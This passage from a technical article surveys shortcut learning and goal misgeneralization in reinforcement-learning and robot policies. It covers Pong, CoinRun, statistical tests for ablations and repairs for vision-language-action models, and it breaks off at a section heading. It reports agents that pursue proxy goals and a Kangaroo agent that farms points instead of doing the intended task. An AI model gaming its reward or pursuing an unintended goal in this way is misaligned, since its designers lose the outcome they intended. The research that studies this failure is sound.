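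It could do so because the game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball, with a small delay. Over 100,000 frames, the heights of the ball and paddle had a correlation of 99.6 per cent. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle a more reliable cue than the ball.

The correlation comes from how the game moves the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball whatever the agent does. It can't come from a trained agent's habits, because a random agent played those 100,000 frames. This shortcut is therefore not a case of policy confounding, and more exploration would probably not have removed it.

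Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible but left it playing. A player who watches the ball can still return it, but the SCoBots' scores fell to the level of random play, as did the scores of ordinary networks that play from the screen image. In normal Pong, a random agent averages −20.7 points and the trained agents averaged 16 to 17.

Hiding the opponent also gives the networks an unfamiliar image, which could itself have made the agents play worse. In another version of the game, the opponent stays visible but stops moving once it has returned the ball, so its paddle no longer shows where the ball is when the agent has to respond. Agents did worse in this version too, which is better evidence that they were following the paddle.

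Finally, the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects, along with some other inputs they considered unnecessary, and trained new SCoBots. These averaged 17.5 points in normal Pong, compared with 17.2 for the SCoBots that had all the inputs, and they could also play against the invisible opponent. The original policy failed without the input but a retrained one did well, and this combination most strongly suggests a shortcut.

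Saliency maps had given little sign of the problem because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, which is consistent with sensible play. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already raised the problem for a home-made version of Pong, although Delfosse and colleagues describe it as previously unknown. The agent in the 2021 study did poorly against an opponent that moved at random whenever the ball was travelling away from that opponent. The study suggests that agents trained against an opponent that always tracks the ball use the opponent's paddle as an extra indicator of the ball's position.

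### Easier versions of Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) extended the test beyond Pong to other Atari games by editing the game's memory while it ran. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Kangaroo they removed the monkeys and the falling coconuts, and in Space Invaders they moved the protective shields sideways by one or three pixels.

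Most of these changes make the game easier, or at least no harder, so when an agent fails after one of them, added difficulty can't be the cause. To check this, the researchers had about 130 people each practise one of 15 games and then play both the normal and the altered version. People's scores rose on 13 of the games, fell slightly on one and fell clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where the change was a new maze.

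The agents mostly got worse. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15 games. SCoBots did better, with losses below 30 per cent on 9 of the 15, but they had trouble with many gameplay changes.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. Their results are stronger evidence against difficulty as an explanation than for shortcuts. A stationary car is harmless in Freeway, but an agent that has only seen moving cars has had no chance to learn that. Its failure shows that its policy is narrow but, unlike the Pong experiments, doesn't identify a particular cue it relies on. The researchers also chose the 15 games partly because most agents did worse on the altered versions, so 10 out of 15 isn't an estimate of how often agents fail on easier games in general.

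The comparison with people also needs care because the participants played the altered version last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, which may have raised their scores. An agent can also suffer a large drop in performance and still outperform people. Across a wider set of variations, Blüml and colleagues found that IMPALA's average stayed above the level of expert human players.

### The coin and the end of the level

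The Pong agent responded to the wrong object but still returned the ball. An agent can also read the scene correctly and head for the wrong place. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this in CoinRun, a simple game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall.

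When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Reaching the end was a proxy goal because it had coincided with reward in training. The researchers call this failure "goal misgeneralization" to distinguish it from a loss of skill, where an agent gets stuck or dies.

A proxy goal is also different from a badly chosen reward. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb up and rescue a baby kangaroo, but Delfosse and colleagues point out that punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. An agent that stays there and punches is maximising the reward it was given, whereas a CoinRun agent that heads for the end of the level is pursuing something it was never rewarded for.

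The agent did collect some coins by running into them. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that ignored the coin would hit it by accident. Their agent missed the coin less often than such an agent would, even when every coin in its training had been at the end, so the coin may have had a slight influence on it. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study, suggests that its own agent's small advantage of 3.63 per cent may instead have come from the agent becoming good at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

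Changing this behaviour took few counterexamples. When the coin was in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels, agents ran past it far less often, and increasing that share helped further. An agent that never went out of its way for a coin would have lost at most 2 per cent of its reward, so even a small penalty was enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level also worked, and agents trained this way collected coins wherever they appeared.

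A similar change was much less effective in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese that was always in the top right corner. The agents still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained other agents with the cheese anywhere in a square region around the corner, and these agents still relied on its usual location unless the region was quite large.

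The layout of the two games may explain the difference. A mouse that goes to the top right region of the maze and then looks for cheese earns full reward in training but misses cheese placed elsewhere. The equivalent rule in CoinRun is to run right and pick up any coin nearby. An agent following that rule passes most of the level on its way, so it would look successful even if it had only partly learned to seek the coin.

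### Why the coin has to move

Deleting the coin would have been simpler than moving it, but it would not have answered the main question. At least three rules fit everything the agent did in training, and the table shows how an agent following each rule would behave when a tester changes the level.

| Change to the level | Agent that seeks the coin | Agent that goes to the end wall | Agent that moves right |
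|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reaches the end | Reaches the end | Reaches the end |
| Coin deleted | Probably looks for it at the end | Reaches the end | Reaches the end |
| Coin moved to a ledge halfway | Goes to the ledge | Runs past | Runs past |
| Coin moved, and the end wall lets the agent through | Goes to the coin | Stops at the wall | Runs through the wall |

If the coin is deleted, an agent that had learned exactly what its designers intended would probably still go to the end of the level, because coins have always been there. An agent that had learned a shortcut would do the same, and their scores would also match, since no agent can earn a reward without a coin. Deleting an object tests whether behaviour depends on its presence, but if the object has always been in the same place as something else, moving it tests which of the two the behaviour follows.

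Hiding the opponent in Pong was informative because the agent could still follow the ball, which was the intended signal. In CoinRun, the intended signal is the coin, so removing it leaves a well-trained agent with nothing to respond to.

Langosco and colleagues also ran the test in the last row of the table, which distinguishes between the two wrong rules. All 114 times the agent reached a wall it could pass through, it went through. "Move right" therefore describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

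In another maze experiment, agents trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. They went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, not counting those where the red line blocked the way. The training had never separated colour from shape, so whether choosing the gem was a mistake depends on which of the two the designers wanted the agents to follow.

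### Goals or cues

Calling "the end of the level" a goal suggests something more than calling the opponent's paddle a cue. Langosco and colleagues give the word "goal" a testable meaning by comparing two explanations of a path $\tau$ that an agent takes. One explanation averages over agents that pursue some reward, and gives the path the probability $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$. The other averages over fixed policies that pursue nothing in particular, which they call devices, and gives it $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the agent earns little reward in the new situation and, on average,

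$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

They calculated $-\log p$ for agents and for devices in a small grid where the target had moved. A lower number means a better fit. A policy that walked to the target's old position scored 14.1 for agents and 30 for devices, so it counts as goal-directed. A policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when its starting position changed scored 72 for agents and 69 for devices, so it counts as a device.

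The answer depends on which rewards and fixed policies are on the lists. In the grid, every reward on the list was for reaching a particular square, so a policy that walks to a square was bound to look goal-directed. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the lists are hard to choose and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments such as CoinRun.

The mice are a better reason to talk about goals. A mouse trained to reach the top right corner gets there in new mazes, even when it has to move left or down on the way. A list of cues with one action for each would have to be very long to produce this behavior, while "it goes to the top right corner" predicts where the mouse will end up. The prediction also matters for safety because, as Langosco and colleagues argue, an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one that acts incompetently.

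Other results are better described as responses to cues than as the pursuit of goals. "Move right" is hardly more than pressing a button. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests and needed keys to do so. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When given twice as many keys as chests, the agents collected all the keys before opening the last chest, which looks like a goal of collecting keys. But sometimes an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which were pictures of the ones it already had. This wouldn't help an agent whose goal was to have more keys, but a network drawn to anything that looks like a key could easily do it.

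The CoinRun agent doesn't have one consistent goal. PPO trains a network with two outputs, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference. When the agent went through a passable wall, the estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right, away from the goal as measured by the critic's estimate.

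Researchers can look for a goal more directly by changing the network's internal activity. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues trained, mainly one trained with the cheese always in the top right 5 by 5 squares. It identifies eleven channels, each a grid of internal activity, that track the cheese's position. The researchers could partly control where the mouse went by changing the activity in these channels, without changing the picture of the maze.

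Changing these channels is like moving the cheese only inside the network. It supports describing the mouse as having a goal to the extent that the mouse finds its way to the new position through whatever walls are in between. The network would then represent where to go separately from how to get there, unlike a simple link between a cue and an action. But the control was only partial, so something besides these channels must also direct the mouse. The channels may also represent only that cheese is at a given position, in which case changing them amounts to planting a false cue.

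A level with a dead end on the right would help to show whether the CoinRun agent has the goal of reaching the end of the level or has only learned to move right. If the only way to the end began with a few steps to the left, an agent with that goal should take them, while one that had only learned to move right would stay in the dead end.

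## Deciding what a drop in performance shows

Suppose a policy completes 45 of 50 runs with its full input and 38 of 50 with one cue covered. The success rate has fallen by 14 percentage points, but luck can produce a gap of that size. Even a real gap shows only that the policy uses the cue, not that it has learned a shortcut, because the policy may be right to use that cue.

### How many runs are enough

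With $n$ runs in each condition and observed success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, an approximate 95 per cent interval for the true difference is

$$(p_1 - p_2) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

If a policy succeeds in 90 per cent of 50 runs with the cue visible and 76 per cent of 50 runs with it covered, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is about −0.5 to 28.5 points. Covering the cue may make no difference, or it may lower the success rate by more than 25 points. With the same rates in 500 runs each, the interval is about 9 to 19 points, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the drop.

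Identical scores can be just as inconclusive. If the policy completed 45 of 50 runs in both conditions, the confidence interval for the difference would still extend 12 points either side of zero. Narrowing it to 5 points either side would take about 280 runs per condition.

It is better to work out the number of runs before testing. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that telling a 60 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one takes about 356 runs per policy, given a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. By the same calculation, telling 90 per cent from 76 per cent takes about 112 runs per condition. With only 50, a tester would miss a real 14-point drop slightly more than half the time. Testing many cues takes more runs. A tester who checks 20 harmless cues at the 5 per cent level should expect one false alarm, and dividing the 5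 per cent among the 20 tests to prevent this raises the 112 runs to about 210.

Large effects take far fewer runs to detect than small ones. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, tested a robot that wiped up spills. It succeeded 80 per cent of the time with a familiar mug and towel and 28 per cent with unfamiliar ones, and their statistical tests detected the difference within 7 to 14 runs per condition. In another task, a robot put a carrot on a plate 68 per cent of the time when one run in five was meant to include distracting objects, and 59 per cent when two in five were. After 100 runs in each condition, none of the tests was conclusive. If those were the true rates, the tests would have needed about 500. Snyder and colleagues stress that this result leaves open whether the distractors harm the policy.

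If a tester does another 20 runs and recalculates each time the interval just includes zero, a significant result becomes more likely to arise by luck. In the STEP paper's simulations, an ordinary test repeated as the results came in raised more false alarms than it should have. STEP, the method the paper proposes, fixes the maximum number of runs in advance and spreads the permitted risk of a false alarm over them, so the tester can check after every run and stop early.

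Recording how far the policy got also reduces the number of runs needed. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sequential test on graded progress needed up to 50 per cent fewer runs than the best sequential tests that count only successes. In a test for shortcuts, the score has to measure progress on the requested task, or a robot that successfully lifts the wrong object will still earn most of the marks.

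It also helps to use the same 50 starting positions in both conditions. The tester can then apply McNemar's test, which uses only the starts where the two results differ. Suppose that covering the cue turned seven successes into failures and no failures into successes. If the cue made no difference, each of the seven changes was equally likely to go either way, and the chance of such a one-sided result in either direction is $2 \times (1/2)^7$, or 1.6 per cent. But the same totals of 45 and 38 successes could also come from 12 successes becoming failures and 5 failures becoming successes. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 14 per cent of the time.

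Matching starting positions helps less when a policy is erratic. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) describes repeated tests of the same trained networks on a robot arm. If pairs of tests with no successes are left out, a network that succeeded from a starting position the first time succeeded from it again in 39 of 56 cases, but after a failure it succeeded the next time in 23 of 44.

Bias can also affect the results. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends a protocol by Kress-Gazit and colleagues in which testers write down the success criteria first, mix the conditions within one session, and have someone else score the runs without knowing which condition each one used. In an ablation, the scorer should watch video from a separate camera, because the policy's own images would show the mask.

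### Luck in training

More test runs measure one network's performance more precisely, but they can't show how another network would perform if it were trained on the same data with a different random seed (the number that sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples). *Reverse to Advance* (2026) distinguishes this variability in training from uncertainty in testing.

Performance can vary widely between training runs of the same policy. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, Santana and colleagues trained the same driving network 12 times and found that its success rate could change by up to 42 per cent in dense traffic. Starting from a network already trained on photographs reduced the variation from 23 to 4 per cent on empty roads, but only to 38 per cent in dense traffic. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*,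 Cowling (2026) reports that four versions of a robot policy, differing only in their seeds, moved the arm from its resting position in 2, 3, 6 and 10 out of ten runs. The seed mattered much less in *HIVE-Bench* (2026), where scores on simulated robot tasks had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 1.7 points across three seeds and the ranking of the four systems stayed the same.

A test-time ablation needs only one network if the question is about that network. A retraining ablation compares networks trained with and without an input, so it needs several of each. Suppose five networks trained with a cue have true success rates of 84, 88, 90, 93 and 95 per cent, and five trained without it have 62, 70, 78, 82 and 88. The averages are again 90 and 76. But someone who trained only one of each could have got 84 with the cue and 88 without it, and concluded that the cue was harmful. With all ten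 networks, the 95 per cent interval for the difference is roughly 1.5 to 26.5 points, and only training more networks would narrow it.

### Cues that can replace each other

A policy can rely heavily on a cue and lose nothing when it disappears, because another cue takes over. Imagine a car that can tell which way a bend goes from the grass verge or from the skyline. The lane lines stay visible throughout the test, and the table gives the number of trips it completes out of 100:

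| | Verge visible | Verge covered |
|---|---|---|
| **Skyline visible** | 90 | 89 |
| **Skyline covered** | 90 | 30 |

A tester who covers one cue at a time finds drops of 1 and 0 trips and will probably rule out both cues. Covering them together produces a drop of 60 trips. The policy evidently makes little use of the lane lines, which were visible in all four conditions.

The opposite can happen when a policy needs two inputs together. If a robot judges distance by comparing images from two cameras, covering either one may lower its success from 90 to 30 per cent, and covering both may do no further harm. The two drops add up to 120 percentage points, which is more than the original 90. So the drop from removing an input doesn't measure that input's share of the policy's success.

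With 20 suspect cues there are 190 pairs and over a million possible combinations. Removing all the suspects at once takes fewer tests, though the control mask then has to grow too. If the policy still succeeds, the rest of its input is enough under the conditions tested. If it fails, the tester can restore the cues one at a time to see which ones bring success back. In the example, restoring either the verge or the skyline would do so.

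Removing the input that a shortcut relies on doesn't always lower performance. Suppose a policy brakes when it sees either a pedestrian or its own car's brake light turned on. With the light covered, it still stops for every pedestrian, so the number of collisions stays the same. But if it can see the light, the car stays stationary after its first stop, because braking turns on the light and the light makes the policy keep braking. Covering the light would therefore increase the number of trips the car completes.

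A re-pairing test can find such a cue, for instance by switching on the light on an empty road. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) uses a similar test for image classifiers. It calls a spurious feature harmful if the feature alone can trigger the decision, as when a classifier labels bees on a bird feeder as a hummingbird.

### What the score measures

A tester who has only recordings of driving must measure the drop as a rise in open-loop error. Codevilla and colleagues (2018) also tried other ways of scoring the ordinary recordings. Squared steering error had a correlation of only 0.39 with driving success, compared with 0.61 for absolute error. A cruder measure, which checks only whether the network steers in the same direction as the expert (left, right or straight ahead), reached 0.65. A measure that counts a frame as wrong if the error is large relative to the expert's steering angle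 reached 0.64.

They then varied one training choice at a time and checked whether the network with the lowest error was also the best driver. It was in 6 of 12 comparisons using squared error, and in 10 using the relative measure. In one comparison, two networks had almost the same squared error in an unfamiliar town (0.0065 and 0.0066), but one completed 36 per cent of its trips and the other 56 per cent. That difference could be luck, because each test had only 25 trips, of which the networks completed 9 and 14.

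Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for newer planners. For seven of them, the paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between path error (the distance between the planned and recorded paths) and the closed-loop driving score. The ranks in its table give about −0.14, but with seven planners neither figure differs reliably from zero. UniAD had the smallest path error and the second-lowest driving score.

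NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, did much better. It checks whether a four-second plan would cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress, while the other traffic moves as it did in the recording. Its score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving across eight planners. The main exception was SafeDrive, which was third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop, apparently because it drove so cautiously that it incurred penalties for being slow. Aich and colleagues, however, found that in their simulator this kind of score predicted driving less well than an error measure that gives more weight to frames where the network is uncertain, which had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score.

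Open-loop error may be a better guide in a test-time ablation, which compares a network with itself rather than with different networks, as these studies do. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo that found a regular relationship between open-loop error and closed-loop failures within one family of networks, though not across families. But Cowling's results are a reason for caution. He compared held-out error with success in 930 runs of a robot arm that had to put a ball in a basket. Within each type of policy, lower error went with higher success, but no more strongly than the number of training demonstrations alone would predict.

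The policy with the lowest error in that study succeeded in 3 of 110 runs. In 96 per cent of its runs the arm never moved. The recordings couldn't show this problem because the demonstrators always moved eventually. When Cowling removed the idle moments at the start of the demonstrations, success in a matched comparison rose from 2 of 40 runs to 34 of 70, while the held-out error looked slightly worse. He measured the policies' errors over different lengths of time, which explains part of the mismatch between policies but can't explain why the arm stayed still.

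Cowling recommends reporting failures to start separately from failures after starting. One of his policies succeeded in 38 per cent of all runs but in 71 per cent of the runs in which the arm moved, while for another both figures were 73 per cent. In an ablation, this breakdown can show whether removing a camera makes a robot miss the ball or fail to move.

The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a closed-loop score depends on the simulator and on the controller that turns a planned path into steering, as well as on the policy. But such a score does not penalize a car for safely passing a parked van on a different side from the human driver, which open-loop error would count as a large mistake.

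### When it is wrong to use a cue

If the drop is real, the control mask causes no such drop, and the score measures driving, the tester knows that the policy uses the cue. Calling the cue spurious also requires a standard for which cues the policy should use.

The definition of a spurious correlation that statisticians usually use, in which neither thing causes the other, is too strict for a control policy. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and bright nights. Both depend on the phase of the moon, so the brightness of the night is a fair guide to the tide, even though shining a lamp on the sea wouldn't raise it. They found that few machine-learning papers apply the causal definition. Researchers instead object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, fails on new data, isn't one a person would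 use, or causes social harm. Which of these matters depends on what the developers want the system to do.

For a policy, failing in use seems the most important of the four, and it has a precise form. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits a model's average squared error in use into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(h-y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(\bar{h}-y)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(h-\bar{h})^2].$$

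$h$ is the model's output, $y$ is the right answer, and $\bar{h}$ is the output averaged over the spurious feature while the other features stay fixed. The last term is the error added by responding to the spurious feature. If a steering network turns 3 degrees too far left when the grass is on one side and 3 degrees too far right when it is on the other, that term is 9 square degrees.

The equation holds only if, where the model will be used, the feature gives no further information about $y$ once the other features are known. On a road where the grass helps show which way to steer, responding to it can lower the error. Whether the network's response to grass is a shortcut therefore depends on the road.

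This suggests that a cue is spurious for a decision if, somewhere in the policy's intended range of use, following the cue leads to the wrong action even though the intended signal is present. The designers' intentions matter because they determine where the policy will run and what the right action is. Three cues illustrate this criterion.

The next target point on the map is a legitimate cue for choosing a turn, but a car that steers straight at it can leave its lane. On a bend with a radius of 30 metres, a straight line between two points 30 metres apart runs up to 4 metres from the middle of the lane, enough to put the car in the next one. If the points were 5 metres apart, the line would be off by at most 10 centimetres, and steering towards them would be harmless on that bend. Whether this cue is spurious therefore depends partly on how far apart the designers place the points.

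ALVINN's use of the roadside verge would have been fine on a closed track with grass all the way round. It was a shortcut on a highway with bridges, because the policy could have followed the lane line instead. On an unmarked country road, the designers would probably want the policy to use the edge of the grass. A policy for all these roads should follow the verge only when it has no better cue.

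A car's own speed is part of the intended signal for braking on any road, because a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop from 10 metres per second and 40 metres from 20. But a policy with the inertia problem treats a speed of zero as a reason to stay stopped, which is a spurious cue even on the roads where engineers recorded its training data. The range of use must therefore include situations that the policy itself creates.

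The target point on the map and the speed are each legitimate inputs for one decision and spurious for another, so the size of the performance drop after removing one of them can't show whether the policy used it as a shortcut. The test has to interfere only with the suspected spurious use, for instance by moving the target point sideways.

### If every cue fails somewhere

One could object that this makes every useful cue a shortcut. Even lane lines would count, because snow can hide them and roadworks can leave old ones pointing the wrong way. Gardner and colleagues have accepted a similar conclusion for language. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) quotes their claim that all simple correlations between input features and labels in a language understanding problem are spurious, because a word's meaning depends on its context.

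A policy only has to work in the conditions it is intended for, so whether a cue is spurious depends on those conditions. Lane lines can be misleading at roadworks, but that doesn't make them a spurious cue for a policy intended only for dry highways without roadworks. If its designers later allow the same policy to drive through roadworks, lane lines become a spurious cue wherever it should follow the cones instead.

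I find this reply convincing only if the designers write down the range before the test. Otherwise they can excuse any failure afterward. If the van swerves at a bridge, for example, they can say that the range never included bridges. The range also doesn't settle how much a failure matters. A cue that misleads the policy once a year may be worth keeping if the policy would drive much worse without it. Deciding that requires weighing how often and how badly the cue fails against how much it helps the rest of the time.

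### Matching results to claims

The table assumes closed-loop tests with a suitable control mask, except where it says otherwise.

| Result | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Success falls, but the interval includes zero | Any drop is probably no larger than the top of the interval. |
| Success clearly falls with the cue covered, and hardly at all with the control mask | The policy uses the cue in these conditions. |
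| Success falls about equally with either mask | The policy is sensitive to masks. |
| Covering either of two cues does nothing, but covering both causes a clear drop | The policy uses these cues, and either one is enough. |
| Covering all the suspects together does nothing, and the interval is narrow | The policy can manage without them in these conditions, though they may still mislead it. |
| Success clearly rises with the cue covered | The cue misleads the policy in these conditions. |
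| Open-loop error rises, and nobody has tested the driving | The policy's outputs on recorded frames depend on the input. |
| Several networks trained without the input do as well as several trained with it | The task doesn't require the input. The original policy may or may not misuse it. |
| The policy follows the cue when the cue and the intended signal call for different actions | The cue can override the intended signal. |
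| The same, in a situation within the intended range of use | The cue is spurious for that decision, and the policy has learned a shortcut. |

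## Repairing the policy and testing it again

The simplest repair is to train a new policy without the misleading input, which was enough for the driving policy that relied on the brake light. But the input often contains useful information too. In that case, developers can use more varied data or synthetic images to break the link between the misleading cue and the action. If the cue is the policy's own past behavior, they can use one of the remedies for copying. Other repairs mostly keep the same demonstrations and change what the policy receives or how it trains.

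### Removing the input for good

Policies for robot arms usually receive the position of the arm's joints or hand as well as camera images. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, showed that the position input can act as a shortcut. They fine-tuned π0 to put a pen in a holder, with every demonstration on a table 80 centimetres high. The policy succeeded in all 30 trials at that height and in none of the 60 at 72 and 90 centimetres. When they shifted the reported height of the hand to match the new table, the policy succeeded in all 60. They changed only that reading, so the policy must have been relying on the absolute height of the hand.

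More varied demonstrations helped little. A policy trained with ten table heights between 75 and 84 centimetres succeeded only 12 per cent of the time at 72 and 90 centimetres. Zhao and colleagues therefore removed the position input, which required two other changes.

The first change was to the action format, which had to specify how far to move the hand from its current position. If the policy output changes in joint angles, the same output could move the hand differently at two table heights, because the arm could be bent differently even when the wrist camera showed the same picture. Policies that output joint angles, changes in joint angles or absolute hand positions all worked perfectly on the training table but failed every trial with a new table height or a moved pen holder.

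The second change was to the cameras, which now had to provide the information that had come from the joint readings. With only an overhead camera, the policy succeeded in 22 per cent of trials at new table heights and 13 per cent with the holder moved. Adding two wide-angle cameras above and below the hand raised these figures to 98 and 58 per cent. The robots used for two harder tasks, folding a shirt and fetching a bottle from a refrigerator, couldn't carry the wide-angle cameras. Removing the position input still raised success in new positions from 18 to 83 per cent for the shirt and from 12 to 78 per cent for the bottle.

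Removing an input takes almost no computation and stops the policy from reading it directly, but it is the wrong repair when no other input carries the same information. A car needs its speed to judge when to brake, and a robot reaching into a dark cupboard may have only its joint readings to guide it. Whether to remove an input is harder to decide when a policy handles many tasks, since an input that misleads it on one task may be essential for another. Zhao and colleagues also report that their policies could need further training after a change of background, and that an idle arm sometimes moved unexpectedly when its camera showed something new.

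### Hiding inputs at random

A developer who wants to keep an input can hide it during some training steps, so that the policy also learns to act without it. *Robust Bimanual Vision-Language-Action Models via Embarrassingly Simple Modality Masking* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for two-armed robots with a main camera and one on each wrist. The researchers suspected that their policy was matching features between the views, or attending to clutter in front of the idle arm.

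Their method always keeps the main camera visible. During training, it randomly hides both wrist cameras together, the whole instruction, and some of the network's action queries, which are slots where the network gathers information for its output. It hides them by blocking attention, much as Shi and colleagues withheld channels from π0.5, so the images contain no black patches. Nothing is hidden when the policy is in use.

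Average success on three simulated tasks rose from 23.7 to 64.0 per cent. Ordinary modality dropout, which also hides whole inputs at random, reached only 24.1 per cent, and hiding random pieces of the input reached 31.8. The choice of what to hide mattered a great deal:

| What training hid | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.7 |
| Both wrist cameras | 34.0 |
| Action queries | 33.3 |
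| Both wrist cameras and action queries | 60.3 |
| Both wrist cameras, action queries and instruction | 64.0 |
| The same, but one wrist camera instead of both | 32.7 |
| The same, but the main camera instead of the wrists | 37.0 |

Cheng and colleagues say that hiding one wrist camera worked badly because the policy can still match the other wrist view with the main one. The wrist cameras often can't see where an object has to go, which would explain why hiding the main camera also worked badly.

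These results are good evidence that the method improves the policy, but weaker evidence that it removes a shortcut. Hiding the wrist cameras alone raised success by about 10 points, and most of the improvement came from combining this with hidden action queries, which aren't an input. The method also helped in clean scenes like those in training, where any misleading correlation should still have held. On a wider set of ten tasks, success rose from 41.0 to 62.7 per cent in clean scenes and from 3.7 to only 15.1 per cent in scenes with new backgrounds, lighting and clutter. The simulated figures come from single runs, so luck in training could account for some of the differences. On a real robot with unfamiliar objects nearby, success rose from 12.5 to 61.1 per cent over 72 trials.

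### Making the cue harder to use

Task scrubbing keeps every input visible but makes the cue less convenient to learn from. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, developed it for VLAs that choose their task from the camera viewpoint or background instead of the instruction. It adds a small second network during training:

1. The policy's visual encoder turns the camera images into lists of numbers, and the method averages these lists.
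2. A classifier tries to tell from the average which task the robot is doing.
3. Training adjusts the classifier to make it more accurate.
4. When the correction passes back into the visual encoder, the method reverses its sign, so the encoder changes in whatever way makes the classifier less accurate.
5. Meanwhile, the policy learns to imitate the demonstrations as usual. A weight $w$ sets how strongly the classifier's reversed correction counts against this.
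6. After training, the developers discard the classifier.

This doesn't erase the cue, whereas the adversary of Wen and colleagues was meant to erase surplus information about past actions. After training, Gerigk and colleagues could still identify the task from the visual features with a simple linear classifier. Their explanation is that the encoder keeps changing how it represents the cue, so the rest of the network can't learn a stable rule from it. The instruction stays the same throughout, so it is the easier signal to follow.

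They also introduced a measure of how likely a policy is to take the shortcut, the action margin, which requires no robot runs. Suppose task A always came with viewpoint A in training and task B with viewpoint B. The tester takes a recorded first frame from viewpoint B, gives the policy instruction A, and reads the network's internal activity $h$ just before it produces an action. The margin is

$$m = \frac{\|h - c_{\text{task}}\| - \|h - c_{\text{cue}}\|}{\|c_{\text{task}} - c_{\text{cue}}\|}.$$

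Here $c_{\text{task}}$ is the average activity for instruction A with its usual viewpoint, and $c_{\text{cue}}$ is the average for instruction B with viewpoint B. If $h$ is 6 units from $c_{\text{task}}$ and 2 from $c_{\text{cue}}$, and the two averages are 8 units apart, the margin is 0.5. A positive margin means that $h$ is closer to $c_{\text{cue}}$, so the network is preparing something closer to the task that usually goes with the viewpoint. The margin can range from −1 to 1.

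Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, the margin had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how often the robot attempted the wrong task. Measuring the margin is an easy way to compare models before testing them on a robot. But the tester must already know which cue to suspect, and the correlation comes from one simulated pair of tasks. A low margin also doesn't mean the robot will succeed.

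Each cell in the next table gives the percentage before and after scrubbing, averaged over three training runs. "Crossed" tests combine each task with the other task's cue. The cue was the viewpoint in LIBERO and the background colour in RoboTwin, another simulator.

| Policy and test | Success, crossed | Wrong task attempted, crossed | Success, usual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, LIBERO | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
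| π0, LIBERO | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |
| π0, RoboTwin | 0 → 62 | 100 → 0 | 94 → 85 |
| π0.5, RoboTwin | 0 → 39 | 100 → 39 | 97 → 57 |

Scrubbing clearly removed the shortcut from π0. For π0.5 on LIBERO, it worked in two of three training runs, but the network from the third still attempted the wrong task about 90 per cent of the time. π0.5 also succeeded much less often on the usual pairs. SmolVLA never attempted the wrong task even before the repair, yet it failed 90 per cent of the crossed tests, so a policy can have a shortcut rate of zero and still fail most of the time. On a physical robot, where the cup's colour and a towel in the background had both been correlated with the task, one SmolVLA variant went from 0 to 100 per cent success in crossed tests, though with only one trained network per condition.

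The method requires task labels, a trainable visual encoder, and a suitable $w$ for each model and setting. Gerigk and colleagues tested only two tasks at a time. With dozens of tasks, some of which differ visually in ways that matter, it may be harder to suppress the cue without also suppressing information the robot needs.

### Predicting a future that doesn't depend on the view

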